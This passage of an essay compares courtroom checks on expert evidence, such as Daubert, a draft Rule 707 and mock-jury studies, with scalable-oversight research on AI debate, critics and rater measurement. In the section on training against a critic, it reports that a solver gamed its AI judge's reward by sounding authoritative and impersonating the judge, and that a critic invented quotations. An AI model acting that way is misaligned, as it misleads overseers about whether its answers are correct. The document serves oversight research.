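Both studies are more than 20 years old, and they tested judges who had little help. In a real dispute over admissibility, the opposing lawyers file arguments and often have their own expert who can point out a missing control group. Judges can also hold a hearing or appoint a neutral expert. The experiment's results therefore apply most to cases where the other side lacks the money or knowledge to challenge the evidence.

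Those cases may be common in criminal courts. The legal scholar Michael Risinger reviewed rulings after *Daubert* and found that civil defendants usually won their challenges to the other side's experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost. Civil defendants are often companies that can afford experts. If reliability alone explained the rulings, forensic evidence in criminal cases would have to be much better than expert evidence in civil cases, which seems unlikely given the council's review.

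The wording of the rule may matter less than who argues about it. Cheng and Yoon (2005) reasoned that if *Daubert* were much stricter than *Frye*, defendants in *Frye* states would move their cases to federal court more often, but they found no such difference. This evidence is indirect because defendants move cases for many reasons, but it suggests that lawyers did not expect the choice of test to change much.

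### When admission makes evidence more convincing

An imperfect check may be worse than none if it makes people trust weak evidence more. Schweitzer and Saks found in 2009 that people rated the same expert evidence as better and more persuasive when it was presented as court testimony than when they saw it elsewhere, apparently because they assumed a judge had already reviewed it. Under Rule 702, the judge decides only whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to consider, but jurors may take admission as a sign that the expert is right.

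A made-up example shows when this does harm. Suppose 100 experts use sound methods and 100 use flawed ones. Without screening, jurors believe 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and a judge's approval adds ten percentage points to both figures.

| What the judge does | Sound experts believed | Flawed experts believed | Share of believed experts who are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 60 | 40 | 60% |
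| Admits half of each group | 35 | 25 | 58% |
| Admits 70 sound and 30 flawed | 49 | 15 | 77% |

In the second row, the judge cannot tell sound experts from flawed ones. Jurors believe fewer flawed experts only because fewer experts testify, and when they do believe an expert, that expert is slightly less likely to be sound than without screening. The judge's approval is then a persuasive cue, because it raises belief in flawed testimony as much as in sound testimony. In the third row, the judge's ability to distinguish the two groups far outweighs the extra credibility that approval gives flawed testimony. Researchers rarely know which experts in real cases used sound methods, so they don't know how real judges compare with these two.

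Judges could tell jurors what admitting expert evidence means, and that it is not an endorsement. But this instruction would help only if jurors acted on it, and it would not help them find the flaws in the evidence.

### AI output without an expert

An expert who relies on an AI system must already satisfy Rule 702. The rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the system's output without an expert, such as through a witness who ran a face-recognition search but does not know how the software works. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin's point that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

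The Advisory Committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* quotes an early version, which applied Rule 702's four requirements to any "machine-generated" output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, but exempted basic scientific instruments. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

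Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that AI output was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system or whether good test results could be enough.

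In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence and to require advance notice to the other side. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The draft note suggests that judges consider whether someone has tested the system in conditions similar to those in the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it.

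If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output. The judge could still admit it if an expert described how the system was trained and showed that it makes few errors. The 2016 council took a similar view of human examiners, whose measured accuracy on cases with known answers can make up for an incomplete explanation of how they reached their conclusions.

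Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them out of court. AI statements would then be inadmissible unless an exception applied. The committee had considered the existing hearsay rule a poor fit, because it exists to allow cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin answers that courts already have well-developed exceptions for deciding which second-hand statements are good enough to hear.

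The committee did not release its revised draft for comment, and in June 2026 the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which advocates changes to civil litigation rules, wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that an October symposium would consider whether the rule was necessary.

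The Advisory Committee met in Boston on October 15 and began with a panel on deepfakes, which raise the separate question of whether a recording is genuine (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the AI project. Rule 707 therefore remains a draft, and federal judges must handle AI output under the existing rules. Ontario is moving faster. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text ready in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

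## Cross-examination, opposing experts and debate between models

When a judge admits flawed expert evidence, American courts rely on the opposing side to expose it. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to protect jurors from weak science. Menick and colleagues similarly proposed adding a second agent to GopherCite to search for evidence against the first agent's claim. Both approaches depend on lay people recognising a flaw when an opponent points it out, even if they would miss it on their own.

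### Sensitisation and scepticism

Psychologists say that an opponent sensitises jurors if they discount weak evidence more than strong evidence, which helps them tell the two apart. If jurors discount both about equally, the opponent has made them sceptical, which only makes them less lenient.

Suppose jurors hear equal numbers of experts with sound and flawed research, and believe 70% of the first group and 60% of the second. Of the experts they believe, 54% have sound research. If an opponent makes the jurors more sceptical of both groups, they might believe 50% and 40%, which raises that share only to 56%. If the opponent instead sensitises them, so that they are better at telling sound research from flawed, they might believe 68% and 35%, which raises the share to 66%.

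An expert's loss of credibility therefore doesn't show by itself whether jurors have become sensitised to the quality of the evidence or just sceptical. *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019) found that jurors at a county courthouse thought less of a dental expert after a lawyer questioned him about subjectivity and bias, but they would react that way in either case. To separate the two, researchers have to vary the quality of the evidence as well as the opposition to it.

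### Opposing experts

Levett and Kovera (2008) tested the effect of opposing experts in a mock trial about child sexual abuse. Austin (2013) describes the study in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments*. Depending on the version of the trial, the first expert's research was sound, lacked a control group, or contained a confound. Mock jurors then heard either no opposing expert, one who ignored the first expert's methods, or one who discussed them.

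Opposing experts moved verdicts towards their own side whether the first expert's research was sound or flawed. Discussing the methods did not help jurors identify either flaw. Kovera later explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* that the disagreement made jurors question whether scientists generally accepted the research, and so doubt both experts.

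An opposing expert can undo what the first expert taught jurors about judging evidence. In a 1995 experiment by Cutler and Penrod, one expert on eyewitness memory made mock jurors more sensitive to whether a witness had seen the crime under good conditions. When a second expert stressed the research's limits, jurors became less sensitive to those conditions and more sceptical of the identification in general.

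Two later experiments were more encouraging. In a 2009 mock trial about sexual harassment, Levett and Kovera found that an opposing expert who discussed methods helped jurors notice a missing control group, although verdicts did not change. In 2015, Jones and Kovera found that an opposing expert sensitised jurors by using a visual demonstration to show the flaws in the other expert's study and explain why they undermined its conclusions. An opposing expert may therefore need to teach jurors something rather than only contradict the other expert.

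### What cross-examination can teach

Cross-examination has a similarly mixed record. In experiments, a lawyer usually asks either about the expert's credentials and pay or about the research itself. Austin and Kovera tested long versions of both approaches on an expert whose study either had a control group or lacked one. Mock jurors who heard questions about the research rated the study with a control group as more valid. Those who heard only an attack on the expert's credentials rated both studies highly.

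Questions about the research did not help jurors with less familiar problems. In 1999, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert found that such questions did not help mock jurors recognise poor construct validity, meaning that a study does not measure what it is supposed to. Chorn and Kovera's 2019 experiment, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?*, involved 192 mock jurors and an expert who had tested a child's intelligence. In one version, she admitted under questioning that her expectations could have biased the results, and in another, the questioning covered the test's low reliability. Neither line of questioning helped jurors judge the quality of the test. This experiment came from Austin's dissertation, so the two accounts are not independent evidence. In the dissertation's version, it made no difference whether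 a lawyer or the judge asked the questions.

The clearest case of sensitisation comes from Salerno and colleagues, who tested 192 students in six-person juries. The stronger expert's rat study used a proper control group and realistic doses of a chemical, while the weaker expert's used neither. After deliberation, jurors who had heard questions about these flaws rated the strong expert's credibility at 5.1 out of 6 and the weak expert's at 3.5. Jurors who had heard questions only about things like credentials and pay rated the two experts 4.8 and 4.4, respectively. The questions about flaws lowered trust in the weak expert without lowering trust in the strong one.

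This result has two limits as a model for rating answers. First, before deliberation, jurors who had heard about the flaws still rated both experts at about 4.5. The large gap appeared only after the jurors had talked to each other, which lone raters cannot do. Second, the lawyer attacked only the weak expert's research. A clever attack on the strong expert's research might have worked just as well, and lawyers in real trials are free to try one.

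Lawyers seem to attack good research as readily as bad. In a 2002 study by Kovera, Russano and McAuliff, 95% of lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude an opposing expert's study, regardless of its quality. The lawyers questioned the validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. Jurors learn little from such an objection unless they can assess it themselves.

### Debate and consultancy

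In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI models to debate each other. Two models argue for different answers, a less capable judge, human or machine, picks a winner, and developers reward each model for winning. The proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best strategy. In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Letting the debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59% to 89%.

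Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on ratings, such as GopherCite's, because the judge hears only one side, but GopherCite could choose its own answer.

An opponent might weaken persuasive cues, such as a confident tone, by using them too. A consultant has no opponent to do this. In the formula that reward models use, only the gap between two scores affects the choice. If both debaters learn the same confident tone, that tone doesn't change the gap, and the judge's choice depends on what only one side can offer, such as a decisive quotation.

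### When persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts such as short stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns, with people as debaters and judges, and found no significant improvement in accuracy. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer exchanges. Their judges saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

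In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Software marked the quotations that matched the story exactly. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, and AI judges 76%. Without the story or any arguments, the humans were right 60% of the time and the AI judges 48%.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, partly by best-of-n selection of the arguments most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. This finding is the most serious challenge to the argument that selecting for approval produces persuasion instead of truth.

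*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in consultancy, by contrast, Khan and colleagues' judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in this earlier work was too easy to exploit, believing the consultant about 90% of the time. If half the consultants argued for the wrong answer, such a judge could be right at most 60% of the time, because even if it believed every correct consultant, it would also believe 80% of the wrong ones.

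A better judge might have resisted the consultants, so a follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a judge trained to give well-calibrated probabilities. Training models to win debates raised this judge's accuracy by a modest four points or so, while training consultants brought no such gain. The difference between debate and consultancy therefore wasn't entirely due to a gullible judge.

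These results are consistent with the premise that optimisation increases whatever wins approval, because true answers won approval more often when an opponent was present. The story also helped, because it settled the question and usually gave the honest debater better passages to quote. On GopherCite's Red Bull question, the honest debater would have no such passage and would need to argue from common sense.

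### Questions without a hidden text

Debate helps less when the judge has the same information as the debaters. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. Debate still beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters showing the judge passages it could not otherwise read.

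Debate can still help people when no text settles the matter. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved human judgments of claims about COVID-19, while consultancy slightly worsened them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on unfamiliar science and technology topics, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

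| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | 88% | Lower |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Language model | 76% | Lower |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | Up 6.9 points | Down 1.3 points |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
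| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |

The gain for people in Carro and colleagues' experiment is significant but less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so even random changes of mind would have raised its accuracy somewhat. After debate, 53 of 92 people were right, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, unlike in Salerno and colleagues' juries.

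AI judges varied more. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. The table also shows a decline for Claude Sonnet 4, but it was not significant.

### A critic who is free to agree

Consultancy may be an unfairly weak comparison because it forces the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let the first model choose its own answer to a programming or logic problem. In debate, a critic agreed or disagreed with that answer, whereas in consultancy the judge heard only the first model's defence.

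With three of five pairs of models, the critic reduced the judge's false approval rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. This is sensitisation, meaning that the judge got better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

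The other two pairs gained nothing. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked answers itself less often. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the disagreement instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. They also measured only how well the judge labelled answers, and did not train a model on those labels.

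### Training against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train models this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge in place of human raters. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether its final answers were correct. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solver. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

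Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. It learned to write authoritatively and to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every answer impersonated the judge or the critic. This is direct evidence that training on approval can reduce accuracy, although the approval came from an AI judge.

With a critic, the judge's ability to recognise correct answers stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers directly. The stability matters more than the two-point gain at the peak, because a developer who cannot measure accuracy would not know when to stop training.

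When the judge instead compared two solutions side by side, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. This suggests that the critic helped because it had an incentive to find errors, which a second solution does not provide.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. The researchers had told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for objecting, and by late training it rarely did so. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations. Automatic quote checking would have caught those, but not its exaggerated objections to small ambiguities.

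*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026) used best-of-n selection as a stand-in for training. Kenton and colleagues report that rounds of criticism improved accuracy in that experiment, but that optimising the critic added little.

### Why courts and models might differ

General scepticism cannot easily affect the results of debate experiments, because the judge usually has to choose between two answers, one of which is right. If a debate makes the judge equally doubtful of both, the choice stays the same. A juror who doubts both experts still has to reach a verdict, but the burden of proof or other evidence may decide it. A rater who approves or rejects each answer separately can reject everything, so an opposing debater could make the rater harsher without making the ratings more accurate.

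The kind of flaw probably matters too. A judge can see at once that a quotation contradicts the other side's account of a story, but a juror who hears that the person giving a test knew what result to expect must also understand why that could change the result. The mock-jury findings fit this explanation, since opponents had more success with missing control groups than with less familiar flaws.

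Finally, the opponents have different reasons to object. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree, so its disagreement was a sign that something might be wrong. In court, one side calls an opposing expert because it expects the testimony to help, so jurors may reasonably give little weight to the mere fact that the expert disagrees. But Kenton and colleagues' critic was also rewarded for objecting, and training with it still helped, so this difference cannot explain everything.

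An experiment could separate these explanations by giving lay people true and false answers with quoted evidence. Some false answers would rely on a quotation that the rest of the page contradicts, and others on a study with a confound. People would see each answer with no critic, with a critic that must object, or with one that is free to agree. Half would choose between two answers, and half would approve or reject each answer separately.

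If forced choice hides scepticism, a critic would help people choose the true answer over the false one, but would lower their approval of true and false answers by similar amounts when they judge each answer separately. If the kind of flaw matters more, a critic would help people reject the misleading quotation in both formats but do little about the confound. If the critic's incentives matter most, only the critic that is free to agree would help people tell sound evidence from flawed evidence.

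## Measuring persuasion and accuracy separately

A developer who knows which answers are right can count approvals of right and wrong answers separately to tell whether training has made an agent more accurate or only more convincing.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions before training and the same 1,000 afterwards, and one rater judges each answer. All the figures are invented.

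| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 620 |
| Right answers approved | 480 (80%) | 558 (90%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 160 of 400 (40%) | 247 of 380 (65%) |
| Approval rate | 64% | 80.5% |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 75% | 69% |

Approval rises by 16.5 percentage points and accuracy by two. If raters had kept approving 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the two-point gain in accuracy would have raised approval only to 64.8%. The rest of the increase comes from raters approving both kinds of answer more often. An approved answer is now less likely to be right, so anyone who relies on the raters' approval is worse off.

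A much better agent could have the same approval rate. If it got 780 answers right, and raters approved 95% of those and 29% of the wrong ones, approval would again be 80.5%, but 92% of the approved answers would be right.

### Discrimination and leniency

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge tells two kinds of things apart (discrimination) from how readily the judge says yes (leniency). In an example from *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt affect how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

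The theory, applied to raters, assumes that each answer convinces the rater to some degree, and that the rater approves it if this conviction passes some threshold. Right answers are more convincing than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap. If conviction is normally distributed in both groups with the same standard deviation, the approval rates for right and wrong answers determine how far apart the groups' averages are and where the threshold lies.

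Let H be the share of right answers that raters approve and F the share of wrong ones, which is the false approval rate. The function z turns a share into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. Then

discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F)

leniency = (z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Leniency is 0 when the rater favours neither approving nor rejecting, and positive when the rater leans towards approving. Psychologists usually report leniency with the opposite sign, as the criterion c.

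In the invented example, d′ falls from about 1.1 (0.84 − (−0.25)) to about 0.9 (1.28 − 0.39), while leniency rises from 0.29 to 0.83. The raters have become somewhat worse at telling the answers apart and much more willing to approve them.

The overall approval rate barely reflects the loss of discrimination. Had d′ stayed at 1.1 while leniency rose just as much, raters would have approved about 92% of right answers and 61% of wrong ones, for an overall rate of 80.1% instead of 80.5%. The gap between the approval rates for right and wrong answers doesn't separate the two changes either. It shrinks from 40 points to 25 in the example, and leniency alone would have cut it to 30.

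A cue that makes every answer equally more convincing changes these figures in the same way as a rater lowering the threshold. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving the same raters a random, unlabelled mix of answers from the old and new versions. If the raters can't recognise which version produced an answer, they can't apply a different threshold to each version, so any difference in measured leniency comes from the answers.

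Psychologists have already mistaken a change in leniency for a gain in discrimination. Players of Bad News, an online game about misinformation, rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing, and researchers took this as a sign that the game worked. Later reanalyses found that in most of the experiments, players had only become more sceptical of headlines in general. An experiment in India with 1,002 people was an exception, but everyone in it saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Discrimination did not improve, so the second set in the original experiment may have been easier to judge.

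The formula for d′ can be misleading if the two groups have different standard deviations, and researchers cannot tell from yes-or-no judgments whether they do. Asking raters how confident they are solves this problem. Wen and colleagues, for example, collected confidence in five steps from 0% to 100%. With such ratings, researchers can estimate how often raters score a right answer above a wrong one, which measures discrimination without relying on a single threshold.

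### Testing on known answers before and after training

To run the comparison in the invented example, a developer would:

1. Choose questions with established answers that raters are unlikely to know, on the subjects that users ask about.
2. Keep a copy of the agent from before training, and have both versions answer every question with their usual evidence.
3. Have people other than the raters mark each answer right or wrong against the answer key.
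4. Give raters a random mix of both versions' answers without labels, and never show a rater the same question twice.
5. Report accuracy, both approval rates, discrimination and leniency for each version.
6. Compare false approval again using only the questions that both versions got wrong.

The last step matters because training may correct the easy mistakes first. The remaining wrong answers would then be on harder questions, and raters might accept more of them even if the agent had not become more persuasive.

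This test measures the combined effect of training on accuracy and on raters, but it does not show which part of the training was responsible. To find that out, the developer has to train another copy with a different reward, as Wen and colleagues did when they rewarded correctness.

The number of questions the test needs depends mostly on how often the agent is wrong, so it rises as agents improve. About 60 wrong answers from each version give an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point rise in false approval, as in the example. Detecting a 10-point rise with the same probability takes about 390. An agent that is wrong 40% of the time gives 390 wrong answers in about 1,000 questions, but one that is wrong 10% of the time needs almost 4,000.

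A change in discrimination is harder to detect. With 1,000 answers from each version and one rating per answer, the fall from 1.1 to 0.9 could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.45 to a rise of 0.05. Detecting it with 80% probability would take roughly 3,300 answers from each version. These estimates treat ratings as independent, so the number needed could be higher if raters differ a lot.

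Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of human work for their experiments. They paid $1.50 to $3 for each three-minute judgment of an answer to a reading question. At those rates, the 2,000 judgments in the invented example would take 100 hours and cost $3,000 to $6,000, and a test large enough to detect the change in discrimination would cost about three times as much.

The test fails if nobody knows the right answers, which is common with long research reports. Agreement between AI judges is a poor substitute for known answers. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of invented citations, found 52 real papers that an earlier version had labelled as invented. Three AI models judged these papers along with 80 invented citations. Their majority vote was right about 97.5% of the invented citations but only 32.7% of the real papers. Relying on the vote would have repeated the original mistake for most of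 the real papers, and the models' agreement would have made it look reliable.

Questions with clear answers may also differ from the ones users ask, as those in TruthfulQA do. A public test may have been in the agent's training data, or the agent may detect that it is a test and answer more carefully than usual. New questions from real conversations reduce both risks, but experts then have to work out the right answers, and they may disagree.

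In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a similar design. They tested two small open models at four stages of training on maths problems and factual questions. AI raters judged whether each answer was correct, first from the answer alone and then with the model's justification. The models' accuracy rose by as much as 56 points, but the raters got no better at judging answers from the justifications.

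Preference training seemed to make wrong answers harder to catch. On school maths problems, Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers that raters had accepted without seeing a justification. When raters saw one model's justifications, they rejected 72% of these answers after the model's supervised fine-tuning and 60% after its preference training. Comparing only these answers partly controls for the possibility that the remaining mistakes were on harder questions.

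Their main score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a rater gets no advantage from approving everything. But leniency can still affect the score. In the invented example, leniency alone would lower a simple equal-weight average of the raters' accuracy on right and wrong answers from 70% to 65%. Zhu and colleagues also tested justifications instead of citations, and used people only to check the AI raters. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to 40 maths problems, and were right slightly less often with justifications (81%) than without them (84%).

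*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports how often AI judges accepted correct and incorrect answers across 413,562 judgments on one multiple-choice test. That is enough data to measure each judge's discrimination and leniency. However, the judges saw only the option another model had chosen, with no argument or evidence that could have persuaded them.

### Varying truth, support and presentation

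A before-and-after test can show that wrong answers have become more convincing, but not which feature made them so. Researchers can identify the feature by writing several versions of each answer and randomly choosing which version each person sees, as psychologists do in mock-jury experiments.

Each question would have 12 versions, covering every combination of three features:

- **Truth.** The answer is right or wrong.
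- **Evidence.** The answer has no citation, a placebo citation, or a passage that states what the answer claims.
- **Presentation.** The answer is plain, or it uses technical terms, a confident tone and the name of a well-known institution.

For a wrong answer, the supporting passage could come from an unreliable page or from a study that others failed to replicate. A placebo citation should look as relevant and respectable as the real one without bearing on the claim. GopherCite's raters easily rejected random sentences from the right article, and the random links that Ding and colleagues used were obviously irrelevant to anyone who uncovered the address. A better placebo would be a passage of the same length and on the same topic as the real one. Before the experiment, one group should check that the passage looks relevant at a glance, and specialists should confirm that it doesn't support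 the claim.

| Comparison | What a difference in approval would show |
|---|---|
| Placebo citation and no citation, for wrong answers | Whether the mere look of a citation makes errors more convincing |
| The placebo's effect on right and on wrong answers | Whether a placebo acts as a persuasive cue, which needs similar effects on both |
| Supporting passage and placebo | Whether raters respond to what the evidence says |
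| Right and wrong answers, both with supporting passages | Whether raters can spot a false claim that seems well supported |
| Authoritative and plain presentation | Whether style changes approval when the claim and evidence stay the same |

Researchers would need about 390 ratings of each version, or 4,700 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the placebo's effects on right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), each participant judged eight answers for $3.75. At that rate, 4,700 ratings would take about 590 people and cost $2,200 before platform fees. Writing and checking the versions would take more work than collecting the ratings, because the versions should cover at least 100 questions or so. With only a dozen questions, adding ratings would reveal little about how people would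 respond to other questions.

Kim and colleagues came closest to this experiment. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, drawn from a set of 12, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The AI's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. They published how often participants agreed with each kind of answer, so readers can calculate discrimination and leniency from their figures.

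| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination (d′) | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Explanations mainly made people more lenient. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and hardly changed leniency, which is encouraging for agents that cite. But the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted wrong answers, and some participants wrote that they had changed their answer for that reason. The experiment did not test placebo sources, which look relevant but give the reader nothing to check the answer against.

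The negative values also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible from the start.

Other recent experiments cover different parts of the design. Ding and colleagues used a version of the placebo but did not check whether the answers were true. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for checking AI answers against a document. Explanations written by a model made people rely on the answers more and miss more wrong ones, while retrieved passages were a better compromise. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested placebo explanations, but on AI judges, which were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 45.8% with a placebo and 47.9% with a real explanation. With at most 240 judgments per condition, differences of a few points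 could easily be due to chance.

Researchers can also record whether people check a model's answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one way of displaying the model's uncertainty led people to click links for about 20% of incorrect answers and 12% of correct ones. Without any such display, the two rates did not differ significantly.

This kind of experiment shows how each feature affects raters, but not whether training makes an agent use it. The researchers write the answers, and a real agent might never combine the features the same way. To test the effect of training, a developer could count how often each persuasive feature appears in the agent's answers before and after training.

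### Hiding known errors among ordinary answers

Raters may behave differently in an experiment than in their usual work, so a developer can measure their performance on the job by hiding answers with known errors among the ordinary ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes similar checks in US airport security, which projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and in clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

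The developer would take answers that specialists have verified and put one error into some of them. The error could be a wrong figure, a quotation that the rest of the page contradicts, or a source that is irrelevant to the claim. Raters must also get verified answers without errors, because otherwise a rater who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The developer should remove the planted items before training the reward model.

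The results give each rater's discrimination and leniency, which call for different remedies. A lenient rater may only need instructions to demand more evidence, while a rater with poor discrimination may need training or a different subject. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because their leniency changes, and the remedies developed for that would not work if they had become worse at telling faulty items from good ones.

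The developer can also use the results to estimate accuracy on answers that nobody has checked. If A is the overall approval rate, then

share of right answers = (A − F) / (H − F)

For the trained agent in the invented example, the formula gives (0.805 − 0.65) / (0.90 − 0.65), or 62%, which is correct. But if the developer had measured the raters only before training, the formula would give (0.805 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40), or just over 100%. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit whenever the agent changes, using planted errors as convincing as the new agent's own.

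Making suitable errors is difficult. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into scientific papers to test AI reviewers, but the first set was too easy for current models. Making harder ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the main measure was calculated. The test does not count false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades its planted errors by severity, which shows how much the result depends on which errors are planted. The strongest systems caught 57–73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of both the subtle and the blatant ones.

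Human reviewers also miss many planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* read papers with nine major errors added. They found about three on average.

Estimating one rater's false approval rate takes many planted errors. With 100, the margin of error is about ten points either way. If 5% of items contained planted errors, a rater would have to judge 2,000 items to see 100. At that rate, GopherCite's raters, who judged 294 pairs each on average, would have seen about 15 planted errors each, for a margin of 25 points. The average across all 113 raters would still be accurate to within about three points. Adding the planted errors and an equal number of verified answers without errors would increase the rating workload by roughly 10%.

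With so few items, a rater may approve all or none of one kind, which makes d′ infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of items before calculating the approval rate.

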